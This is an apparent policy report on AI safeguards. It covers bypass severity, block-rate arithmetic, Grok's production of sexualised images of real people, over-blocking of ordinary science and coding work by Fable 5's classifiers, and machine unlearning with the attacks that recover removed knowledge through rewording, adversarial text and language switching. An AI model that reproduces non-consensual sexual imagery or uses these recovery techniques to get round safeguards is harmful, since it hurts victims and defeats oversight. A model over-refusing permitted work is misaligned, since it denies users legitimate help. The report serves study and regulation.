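| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The severity scale runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. The finding in the Amazon report would presumably score 0, based on Anthropic's account of it.

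A regulator should be wary of adopting this scale unchanged, because Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which it had argued for the same conclusion. Anthropic's description of Amazon's finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" also fits poorly with its own categories, which list exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. But it is sensible to measure a bypass against what attackers can already do, because without some such comparison a regulator would have to treat trivial and dangerous bypasses alike.

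### What a 99% block rate means over many attempts

Anthropic's 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it does not measure how often the safeguards stop bypass attempts in general. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure is still a useful starting point for working out how much a small failure rate matters when an attacker can keep trying.

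If each attempt has a chance p of passing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, which by the same formula corresponds to a chance of nearly 7% per attempt.

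Real attempts are seldom independent, because resending a request usually gives the same result. Suppose one technique in a hundred always works and the others never do. Someone who picks a technique at random has a 1% chance of success on the first attempt, and still a 1% chance after repeating that technique a hundred times.

An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than 63%. Anthropic allows for this in its tests by giving an automated attacker 400 calls to the model, telling it when the safeguards have blocked a request, and letting it go back and try something else. A successful technique can also spread, and the chance of success for people who copy it may be close to 100% until the provider notices.

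Outside tests of Opus 5 suggest that repeated automated attacks often fail to get past its safeguards. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times on each of a set of example tasks and completed none of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker should have completed about 78% of the tasks. Either the true chance was much lower or the attempts kept failing for the same reasons. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards and completed one task, using prompts tailored to it. Anthropic does not expect those prompts to work readily on other tasks.

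Account bans change the sum by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose the provider has a chance b of closing the account after each blocked attempt. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p = 1% and b = 10%, that comes to about 9%. But if the attacker can open ten accounts, one after another, the chance rises back to about 62%. How well bans work therefore depends on how reliably checks stop banned users from returning under another name.

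A provider cannot ban users after a single flag, because most flags may be mistakes. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If each request came from a different person, banning users on the first flag would ban about a hundred innocent users for every attacker.

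Monitoring can limit the damage after a bypass succeeds. Anthropic says it aims to make bypasses slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Monitoring helps most against attacks that need sustained assistance from the model. It helps much less when a single output causes the harm, such as a sexualised picture of a real person, because the user already has the picture by the time anyone reviews the logs.

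### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

Attackers needed little persistence to get such pictures from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Desmarais (2026) reports for Euronews that xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in summer 2025. By early January 2026, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

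British regulators responded within days. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, asked X and xAI what they were doing to comply with it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 12 January Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had met its duty to protect people in the UK from illegal content. It wanted to know what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it.

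xAI began with an access limit. On 9 January it restricted image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, whose card details would in theory make abusers easier to identify. Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune (2026) that this was not a solution. It also left an obvious gap, because the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without subscribing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted.

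On 14 January X announced broader measures. According to the German broadcaster DW, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It also said it had blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where that is illegal. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) called the retreat a rare win for regulators. Ofcom welcomed the measures but continued its investigation.

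Gaps in the restrictions appeared almost at once. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. TechSpot reported The Verge's finding that undressing edits still worked in the UK through X's and Grok's apps and websites, even with free accounts.

Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK ran the most systematic test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented or was especially vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. The samples are too small to rule out chance as the cause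 of the fall. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical request.

The comparison with rival chatbots is particularly damaging to xAI. An image service usually has difficulty establishing consent, but the reporters' requests stated that there was none. A trained refusal or an input classifier could have acted on the request alone, and the rivals' results show that a provider can stop such plain requests. Because the reporters did not try to disguise their purpose, the test does not show how well the rivals would resist a determined attacker.

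Reuters' tests also don't show that X's announcement was false. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many sexualised images as before, while the Grok chatbot still produced them on request. The promised block on generating such images applied only in some countries, and the published totals don't separate American from British tests. Reporters did not request full nudity or sex acts, so the results don't show whether Grok would have made the material that the EU's new ban covers.

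X and xAI did not answer Reuters' questions about what they had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies retrained the model or only added filters. The European Commission announced its own investigation into X on 26 January. A regulator in this position would do better to test every app, website and account type that gives access to the model than to rely on the company's description of one of them.

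### The cost in blocked legitimate work

Unlike xAI, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company said at launch that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every fallback, justified or not, so it is not a false-positive rate. An average over all sessions also does not show how often the classifiers interrupt people in the affected fields.

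Anthropic's testing gives a better idea of the effect on technical work. FrontierBench v0.1 is a set of 74 difficult computing tasks, with an emphasis on science and engineering. According to the Opus 5 system card, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls, spread over 26% of trials. Opus 5's classifiers flagged 5% of calls, spread over 4% of trials. Opus 4.8 took over the flagged calls for both models.

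This probably lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5 scored 33.7%, compared with 44.4% for Opus 5 and 18.7% for Opus 4.8, which did part of Fable 5's work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% without triggering any classifier. Anthropic does not say how many of the flags were mistakes, but a benchmark on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs seems unlikely to contain much real misuse.

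The classifiers seem to cause most of this over-blocking. With them off, Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of the sensitive but acceptable requests in Anthropic's test. The effect is clearest in biology, because Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 until it could build a narrower filter. An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 at launch and reports that the classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered every question. Nobody has reviewed that test, but the result fits the policy Anthropic announced.

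DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The new 30-day data retention policy, which makes misuse easier to investigate, also hindered evaluation because it led some organisations to withhold their private test questions.

Anthropic said the classifier that ended the suspension would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company relaxed the restrictions with later models. It expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps developers fix their own programs. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code are more likely to look. Anthropic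 also allowed source-code searches on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5.

### Wider access for security professionals

A provider can reduce the burden on legitimate users by lifting some restrictions for selected groups. For example, members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, get Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a separate tier that would give selected biology researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

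Opus 5 has a more open arrangement. Security workers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts the blocks on activities such as finding software flaws for rewards. Businesses can also apply to use the model for penetration testing, in which they try to break into a system with its owner's consent. An order against writing exploits for the general public could still allow this kind of approved access, but a ban on writing them for anyone would require the provider to end it.

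OpenAI offers tiered access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Kelly quotes the company's warning that, in the meantime, its classifiers may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear to involve cybersecurity.

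With access tiers, the provider does much of its screening by judging users rather than requests. That suits exploit writing, where the same request can be lawful from a company's own tester and criminal from someone else. But the provider then has to detect false applications and stolen accounts, and keep whatever identity information a regulator might later ask about. Anthropic had already vetted the organisations using Mythos 5 when the June order arrived, but it still had to cut them all off because the order's restrictions depended on each individual user's nationality.

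## How unlearning algorithms change a model

Unlearning algorithms change a model's weights, unlike filters and access limits. They usually do this by training the model further on examples of what it should lose. Ideally, researchers compare the result with a model that was never trained on those examples.

### Retraining, and a way to make it cheaper

Exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the data, is the most dependable way to remove that data's influence from a model. Approximate methods are less exact but use less time and memory, according to *ERASER* (2023), a paper on unlearning in hosted services.

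Bourtoule and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made exact unlearning cheaper with a scheme called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. A developer has to adopt it before training begins:

1. Divide the training data into S shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and divide each shard into R slices.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the weights before each addition. The models exchange no information.
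3. To answer a query, put it to every model and combine the answers, for example by majority vote.

When someone asks for a record's deletion, the developer finds its shard, loads the copy of the model saved just before training on the slice containing the record, and resumes training without that record.

If training time grows in proportion to the data, as Bourtoule and colleagues assume, deleting one record takes 1/S as long as full retraining, because only one of the S models has to be retrained. Slicing saves a little more. Each stage of training covers all the slices added so far, so with R slices per shard the developer repeats, on average, (2R + 1)/(3R) of that model's training. With 20 shards and 10 slices per shard, this comes to 70% of one-twentieth, or 3.5% of the time needed to retrain everything.

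*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that the saving disappears quickly when the deletions are scattered. If K records fall at random among S shards, the expected share of shards affected is 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. With 20 shards, 20 records affect about 64% of them, and 100 records affect more than 99%. An order about exploit code could concern many thousands of documents, so the provider would have to retrain nearly everything.

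A developer who can predict deletion requests can arrange the shards around them, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022). For exploit code, the developer would put all the relevant documents in one shard. But a developer who can identify those documents before training could leave them out instead.

SISA also produces many weak models instead of one strong one. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but needs additional techniques to limit the loss of accuracy on complex ones. Twenty language models each trained on a twentieth of the text would presumably be much worse than one trained on all of it.

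### What it means to be close to the retrained model

Approximate methods start from the finished model. The (ε, δ) definition introduced earlier requires that any given property be about equally likely in unlearned and retrained models. Suppose a model was trained on a biography, and 2% of models retrained without it would still guess the occupation of the subject's father. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most about 3.2% of unlearned models may give the right occupation. The condition also applies in the other direction. If no unlearned model gave the right occupation, the method would fail, because 2% of retrained models would.

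Researchers usually replace this condition with one they can measure, by training a model without the forget set and comparing its scores with the unlearned model's. This is feasible when the forget set consists of records. For example, TOFU, a widely used test, contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, so its designers can fine-tune one model on the full set and another on the set without the authors chosen for deletion.

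An unlearned model cannot be compared with a retrained one when the target is a whole field of ability, because nobody can list all the sources of that ability. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, note that no retrained model exists for WMDP, so they aim for 25%, the score expected from blind guessing. This differs from the retraining standard, because a model retrained without hazardous papers would still know general biology and might well score above 25% by reasoning from it.

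### Gradient ascent

Most approximate algorithms for language models take a trained model, a forget set and a retain set, and adjust the weights to minimise

L = L_forget + λ L_retain.

L_forget is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is low when it behaves well on the retain set. The number λ sets how much weight the retain set gets. Algorithms differ mainly in how they define L_forget.

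Gradient ascent uses the simplest definition. Ordinary training makes a text x more probable by minimising −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives it. Gradient ascent removes the minus sign:

L_forget = log p(x), averaged over the forget set.

Each step makes the forget texts less probable by changing every weight that contributed to their probability. The basic form of the method has no retain term.

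Gradient ascent tends to wreck the model because its loss, log p, has no lower limit. As p, the probability the model gives the correct word fragment, approaches zero, log p falls towards minus infinity, so the algorithm never reaches a minimum. In ordinary training, the push on the correct fragment's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the model improves. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of this push, which grows from 0.1 when p is 90% to 0.99 when p is 1%, so training pushes hardest on fragments that the model has already stopped predicting.

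The forget texts also consist mostly of ordinary language. Training a model to make a virology paper improbable makes the paper's grammar and common words improbable too, and the model uses the same weights to produce grammar elsewhere. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark study first released in October 2025, describes the usual outcome as collapse.

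*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that gradient ascent moves a model's weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. A provider that used gradient ascent could therefore ruin a model's prose without deleting what it had been ordered to delete.

A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, which helps but often not enough. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used it to make a 3-billion-weight Llama model forget facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. When they trained with a narrow set of questions, the model's accuracy on unrelated general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%.

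### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It adapts a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse ones, which here are the forget texts. Its inputs include a frozen copy of the original model. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget text, divided by the probability that the original gave it. The loss is

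L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the brake.

Differentiating the loss shows how the brake works. An NPO step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods behave identically. As r falls, the multiplier shrinks towards zero. With β = 0.1, it is down to 0.18 by the time the text is ten billion times less probable than at the start. Because r covers a whole passage, the drops in probability of its fragments multiply together, and a passage of 100 fragments becomes that improbable once each fragment is about 21% less probable.

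NPO can still change weights throughout the model, and its forget loss doesn't distinguish hazardous content from the language around it. When NPO fails, the model typically still performs acceptably on multiple-choice tests but can no longer write properly. NPO also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead of the forgotten answer. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, a model trained with NPO to forget facts about a real singer's legal guardianship answered a question on the subject by inventing a sexual scandal about her.

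### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the activations inside the model and ignores the probabilities of its outputs. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as

L_RMU = ‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + β‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖².

Here M(x) is the current model's activations at a chosen layer on text x, and M₀(x) is the frozen original model's activations at the same layer. The texts x_f and x_r come from the forget and retain sets. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets how far along it the target lies, and β weights the retain term. The first term of the loss moves activations on forget texts towards the target c·u, and the second keeps activations on retain texts close to the original model's.

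The algorithm draws the random vector u once, at the start. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), it picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each component, then scales the vector to length 1. A variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's size in proportion to the size of the original activation on the forget text.

The weight changes are unusually local. Shkabrii and colleagues report that the original implementation measures activations at layer 7 and updates only one kind of matrix in layers 5 to 7. Later layers keep their weights but receive different input. When every forget text produces roughly the same activations at layer 7, the later layers have little information for distinguishing these texts.

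This collapse also causes RMU's typical failure, the loss of related knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small model on the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to nearly the level of guessing, but it also reduced accuracy on the subjects from 99% to 19%. Tuning the layers and other settings did not solve this problem.

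### One hazardous question before and after RMU

Fan and colleagues applied RMU to an 8-billion-weight Llama model, using biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then asked the model WMDP questions, including one on RNA virus genome synthesis about the risk that comes with obtaining virions (complete virus particles). The correct answer is B, re-creating dangerous pathogens.

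Before unlearning, the model chooses B and gives the same answer in free text. With RMU in its usual configuration, the first few layers still process the question as before. The altered matrices then push the activations towards the random target, so the later layers receive much less information about the question. The model now chooses D, accelerated biological research, and in free text it writes "it is not the way it is added by someone".

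The same Llama model after NPO also chooses D, but its free answer is the string "@nate" repeated several times. RMU keeps the model's internal scores for the four letters near their original range but changes their order, while NPO pushes all four similarly low, far below the scores of the fragments that make up the gibberish. A multiple-choice test uses only the four letters, so both methods appear equally successful on it.

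A model retrained without biosecurity papers would probably do neither. B is the only option that sounds dangerous, so a model that knew no virology might still pick it. On this question, at least, both methods seem to have moved the model further from the original than retraining would have.

### RMU's scores in 2024

Li and colleagues announced in 2024 that CUT, an early version of their method, reduced WMDP scores "to random chance" and left general knowledge almost unchanged. The scores listed on the released model's page, for *Zephyr RMU*, are slightly less impressive.

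| Test | Zephyr 7B | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 |

The model lost about 84% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from random guessing in biology, and 83% in cybersecurity. Some of the remaining above-chance accuracy may reflect skill at guessing from the options. This was a strong result for 2024, with few apparent side effects, but the method's developers reported it themselves and used multiple-choice questions to test the hazardous subjects.

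### Editing a single fact

Locate-and-edit methods aim at single facts, such as one person's phone number. The researcher first looks for the layer that supplies the fact, for instance by disturbing activations and checking which disturbances change the answer. The next step treats a matrix W in that layer as a lookup table. It receives a vector k that represents the subject and returns a vector Wk, which later layers turn into the answer. To make it return a different vector v, the simplest edit is

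W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input q, the output shifts in proportion to the overlap between q and k, so outputs for unrelated inputs barely change. More refined versions also adjust the edit so that it affects common inputs least. To suppress a fact, the researcher picks a v that leads to a refusal or a harmless alternative.

The edit is small and precise, but it works only if the fact is stored where the researcher found it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that this is only approximately true in large models. An edit tied to a person's name may not change the model's answer when a user gives the phone number and asks whose it is. The approach is also poorly suited to removing a broad ability such as exploit writing, which involves far more than a list of facts. Even removing the facts would require thousands of edits, which could interfere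 with one another.

### Answers in free text

By 2025 there were enough algorithms for a systematic comparison, and Fan and colleagues tested twelve on the 8-billion-weight Llama model. Besides the usual multiple-choice accuracy, they measured how often a freely written answer contained the correct one. This rate was 70% for the original model, 2% after NPO and 16% after RMU. Among the methods that teach refusal, it ranged from 7% to 38%. Two other automatic judges gave similar results.

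NPO's 2% result makes it look better than it is, because a model that outputs gibberish also fails at everything else. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where this loss of other abilities is clear.

| Measure on Qwen2.5-14B | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP, free text (lower is better) | 28% | 34% |
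| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 72% | 76% |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (MathQA) | 51% | 53% |
| School mathematics, written out (GSM8K) | 0% | 90% |
| Following written instructions (IFEval) | 14% | 45% |

One of the two models can't work through a single school mathematics problem, but a regulator who saw only the multiple-choice rows would think them nearly equivalent. RMU had the best overall balance of the twelve methods, but after it was applied, Qwen could still answer about a third of the hazardous questions in free text. The 14-billion-weight test compares only two methods, and neither reached 25% even on multiple choice.

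### Specifying what to keep

A forget set can't list every harmful request. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a method that needs only a retain set, such as medical instructions, and is meant to make the model lose everything else.

The forget texts come from the model itself. It generates text, on the theory that its outputs reflect what it knows, and the algorithm minimises log p on that text while training normally on the medical data. For text of T fragments and a vocabulary of V fragments, the average of log p over the model's own outputs equals

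KL(p‖uniform) − T log V,

where KL measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every fragment the same probability. The second term is fixed, so minimising the whole drives predictions on non-medical text towards uniform noise. Unlike gradient ascent on a fixed text, this loss has a lower limit, which the model reaches when its predictions are uniform.

Sasaki and colleagues tested the method on four models of 1 to 7 billion weights, using harmful questions wrapped in 20 kinds of jailbreak prompt. On OLMo-2-7B, unlearning reduced the attacks' success rate from 29.2% to 0.3% on one question set and from 26.6% to 0.2% on another. Average accuracy on four medical tests fell from 50.6% to 47.5%. After conventional unlearning with 40,000 listed harmful examples, about 42% of the attacks still succeeded.

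Part of that result comes from a filter that replaces the model's noise with a fixed refusal when its predictions are close enough to uniform. Relying on this filter is less of a weakness than relying on most others, because someone who removed it would presumably get nonsense rather than the harmful answer.

The greater limitation, which Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method suits a model with a well-defined job, such as a medical or mathematics assistant, but is poorly suited to a general-purpose model. It would also work poorly for the exploit-code order if the product were a coding assistant, because the retain set would have to include the programming skills used to write exploits.

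### Making the next word unpredictable

Shkabrii and colleagues propose PINT, a gentler alternative to RMU's collapse of activations. A model can recite a text only if its activations at each point carry information about which fragment comes next. PINT tries to remove this information on the forget set while leaving the activations free to differ from one another.

It measures the connection with a statistic known as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For m positions in a batch of forget text,

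HSIC = (1/m²) tr(KHLH).

Each entry of the matrix K measures how similar the activations are at two positions. The matching entry of L is 1 if the same fragment comes next at both positions, and 0 otherwise. H subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The value is high when similar activations tend to precede the same fragment, as they do in memorised text. PINT lowers this value while keeping activations on the retain set close to the original model's.

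The appeal of this loss is that it comes with a theorem. Let EM be the share of fragments in the forget text that the model predicts correctly, and EM₀ the share it would get right by luck. Then

EM − EM₀ ≤ C √HSIC.

C depends on the model and could in principle grow as HSIC falls. Shkabrii and colleagues computed both at many settings, on models of up to 7 billion weights, and C never grew enough to cancel the improvement. The theorem limits recitation of the forget texts themselves but gives no guarantee about the same knowledge learned from other documents.

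PINT reduced accuracy on the invented people's occupations to near guessing while keeping 97% accuracy on their university subjects. On Llama-3-70B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the general knowledge score fell by only 0.2 points. These are excellent results, and a model with 70 billion weights is much closer in size to commercial models than those used in most tests in this field. However, the results come from the method's inventors, and the largest test used only multiple-choice questions.

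MUSE News offers the most informative comparison because it includes a retrained model. Its forget set is 889 BBC articles published after August 2023. MUSE fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on these and other articles, and a second copy on the other articles alone. The second copy, which serves as the retrained model, had never seen the forget set because Llama 2 was released before those articles were published.

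When asked to continue the articles word for word, PINT did as badly as the retrained model while preserving 91% of the original model's usefulness, which the benchmark measures with questions about other articles. Carefully tuned gradient ascent preserved 83% and RMU 68%. Results were much worse on questions about the facts in the forgotten articles, where no method, including PINT, got down to the retrained model's level without losing at least a third of the original's usefulness. It seems to be much easier to stop a model reciting a text than to make it forget the information in the text, and an order about a dangerous field is mostly concerned with information.

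The retrained model is also an imperfect target for unlearning because it can invent facts. When asked about the parents of an invented author whose details it had never seen, a retrained model said the father was a doctor and the mother a military officer. The original model had correctly answered florist and game developer. PINT, tuned to a similar level of forgetting, answered actor and professor of literature. Judged by closeness to retraining, PINT succeeded, even though both of its answers were false. A real person who asked for erasure may not consider invented details about them an improvement.

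### The same fact asked another way

Refusal-based unlearning avoids invented answers by training the model to decline. The basic loss is −log p(refusal | question), averaged over questions about the forget topic, so the model learns to produce something like "I don't know". Peleg and colleagues' more elaborate version, JensUn++, rebalances the forget and retain losses during training. It also pairs forget questions with chosen retain questions to teach the model which to refuse and which to answer.

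They also built a stricter test, called SUITE, which covers 25 facts per topic and uses three types of question for each fact. A direct question names the topic, for example by asking how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the answer and asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch. An indirect question describes the topic without naming it, for example as the disaster of January 1986. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. These are questions an ordinary user might ask, not attacks.

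The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that a 3-billion-weight Llama model still revealed. For the first four columns of figures, the researchers trained the model only with direct questions about the disaster. For the last column, they used SUITE's broader training set, which includes reverse questions.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any form | Any form, broader training |
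|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

After unlearning with RMU, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts, but other ways of asking recovered all of them. An evaluator who used only direct questions would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked. Broader training data corrected this problem for NPO but not for RMU. Each fact counts for four percentage points and the figures cover a single topic on a small model, so the differences between the best methods mean little, but the gap between 4% and 100% is too large to dismiss. Part of that gap may arise because Li and colleagues designed RMU for long documents about a broad field, not for short questions about one event.

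JensUn++ did best, and after the broader training it barely lowered accuracy on the retain questions, from 51.1% to 50.5%. But it is designed to suppress knowledge by teaching the model to refuse questions on a topic, and Shkabrii and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo learned refusals. Shankar and colleagues surveyed the field up to mid-2026 and found that none of the families of methods they reviewed produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

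Under ordinary questioning, current methods can bring multiple-choice scores on hazardous subjects close to the level of guessing, and PINT did so on a model with 70 billion weights. WMDP does not test each fact in direct, reverse and indirect forms, so a score of 28% does not show how often the same model would reveal the knowledge to a user who asked in a different way.

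## How removed capabilities are recovered

Researchers have recovered much of the removed knowledge for most of the unlearning methods they have attacked, sometimes with very little work. How much an attacker can recover depends on whether they can only send text to the model, can fine-tune it through a service, or have its weights.

### Measuring a recovery

Written as a formula, the recovered share introduced earlier is

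recovered share = (accuracy after attack − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

Suppose a model originally scored 64% on hazardous questions, then 31% after unlearning and 58% after an attack. If random guessing would score 25%, the recovered share is (58 − 25) / (64 − 25), or 85%.

The formula does not include the score after unlearning, so its result means little unless unlearning first brought accuracy close to chance. Even in this example, the 31% model keeps (31 − 25) / (64 − 25), or 15%, of its original above-chance accuracy before any attack. If unlearning had lowered the score only to 50%, the formula would give a "recovered" share of 64% for an attack that achieved nothing. When unlearning brings the score to exactly 25%, the formula gives the fraction of the lost accuracy that the attack restores.

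For questions with free-text answers, the chance of guessing correctly is usually close to zero, so the recovered share is the new score divided by the old one.

### Recovery through text alone

An ordinary user of a hosted model can only send it text, but that can be enough to recover a removed capability. Peleg and colleagues showed, by rewording questions, that unlearning may not carry over to every way of raising the same subject. If a model gives wrong answers only when its activations indicate a hazardous topic, wording that disrupts this detection may restore the right answers.

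Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods by rewording the WMDP biology questions in a range of simple ways. The original Zephyr model scored 66.5% on these questions. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) lowered the score to about 30%, but one kind of rewording raised it to 57.3%, a recovered share of 78%. Rewording barely changed the scores for the other seven methods. Four of those seven had also lowered the model's general knowledge, so part of their resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

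Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU, one of the methods that held up, removes knowledge robustly. An earlier and more aggressive set of attacks suggests otherwise. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked three versions of Zephyr: the published RMU version, one they had trained with NPO, and one they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. They used the models' weights to search for text that would bring back correct answers. The search used only six questions, but the text it found for the RMU model raised accuracy on the biology test from 29.9% to 53.9%, a recovered share of 73%.

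The recovered knowledge was not always usable. Some of the texts restored fluent conversation, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that worked best on multiple-choice questions did not always restore it. Recovering 73% therefore does not mean that a user would get 73% of the original help.

The difference between the two studies matters when a provider decides how to release a model. Finding such a text required access to the weights, but anyone who can prompt the model can then use it. Keeping the weights private prevents this kind of search, although attackers can still experiment by hand. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can run the search and publish the result for everyone else.

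Edited facts can also be recovered. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used five locate-and-edit techniques on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. One edit, for example, made the model call a quarterback a midfielder. The researchers used 1,000 edited facts to search for a text that would bring back the original answers, then tried it on 1,000 others. On average, the text restored the original model's answer for 49.0% of the second set.

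### Asking in another language

Changing the language is a simpler way to depart from the text used in unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated the TOFU questions about invented authors from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the facts in one language. Then they trained it, in the same language or another, to say it did not know the answers to questions about two of the 200 authors.

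The table shows how often the model's answers about those authors still matched the truth, as a score out of 100. The questions were in the language the model had learned the facts in.

| Language of learning | Before unlearning | After unlearning in that language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
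| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

When the model had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning them in English had no effect on the Chinese answers. For German and Turkish, about half of the knowledge remained. A provider that built its forget set from English documents and tested only in English would not detect the remaining knowledge.

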